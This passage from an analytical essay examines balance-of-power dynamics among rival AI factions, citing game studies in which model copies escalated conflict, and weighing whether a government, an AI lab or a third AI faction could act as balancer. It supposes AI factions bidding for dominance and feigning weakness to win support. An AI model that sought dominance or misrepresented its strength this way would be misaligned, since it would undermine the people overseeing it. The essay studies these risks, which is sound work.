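Rival factions might run copies of the same model, or models with very similar training. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites evidence that similarly trained agents can converge on correlated strategies, and finds that stronger models can make a group worse off when resources are limited. In Payne's games between copies of the same model, the outcome depended heavily on the strategy the copies shared. Two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed restrained for 40 turns, while two copies of Claude escalated so quickly that their game was over by turn 7. The scenarios differed, so the contrast is not entirely due to the models.

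In the earlier illustration with five independent ministers, each 80 per cent likely to be competent, a balance that could survive one incompetent minister had a 74 per cent chance of holding. Five copies of one AI minister would be either all competent or all incompetent, so the balance would have a slightly better chance, 80 per cent. But if the balance could survive two incompetent ministers, its chance of holding would rise to 94 per cent with independent ministers and stay at 80 per cent with copies, because the copies would all fail together. Copies are also vulnerable to the same deception, so a false command that worked on one could work on all of them at once.

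### Who could be the balancer

A balancer needs enough strength to decide the contest, safety from both sides, freedom to change partners and no wish to dominate. It also has to act early. Suppose again that A and B each have a strength of 45 and the balancer has 10. If A grows by 10 per cent a month while B stays the same, A reaches 55 in a little over two months, and the balancer can no longer put B ahead. An assessment as long as METR's would finish about two weeks too late.

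A government's weight comes from its police, its army and its control over the electricity that data centres use, among other sources. But if it can switch off both factions, it is their ruler, so they do not live under anarchy. It would become a balancer only if it lost that control or the factions were abroad, and its weight might then be too small. It would also depend on AI systems for advice about which side was weaker. Its choice of sides would be limited, because few governments could openly help a foreign faction against one that domestic companies had built. Their power to demand information is an advantage. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena what Anthropic withheld from METR's published report.

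An AI laboratory would know more than a government about at least one of the systems. But it would struggle to be neutral, because it built one of the contenders and wants that system to succeed, much as Louis XIV's France wanted to be both arbiter and leading power. It also may not be free to withdraw its support. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration at Anthropic. On a simple reading, a company in that position would fall from twice its old pace to about 1.2 times if it stopped using AI in its research, while its competitors continued to use it.

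A third AI faction could meet more of the requirements. It could be as fast as the others and might be about as strong. If the others could read its code, it could prove to them that it would always join the weaker side, which would partly answer the objection that nobody restrains the balancer. But it would need a reason to accept this role rather than bid for dominance or merge with one of the others. It could also be biased towards a faction similar to itself, since *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* notes that strategies with similar rules for cooperating can recognise each other. And if both sides knew it would help the weaker one, each would have reason to appear weaker than it was.
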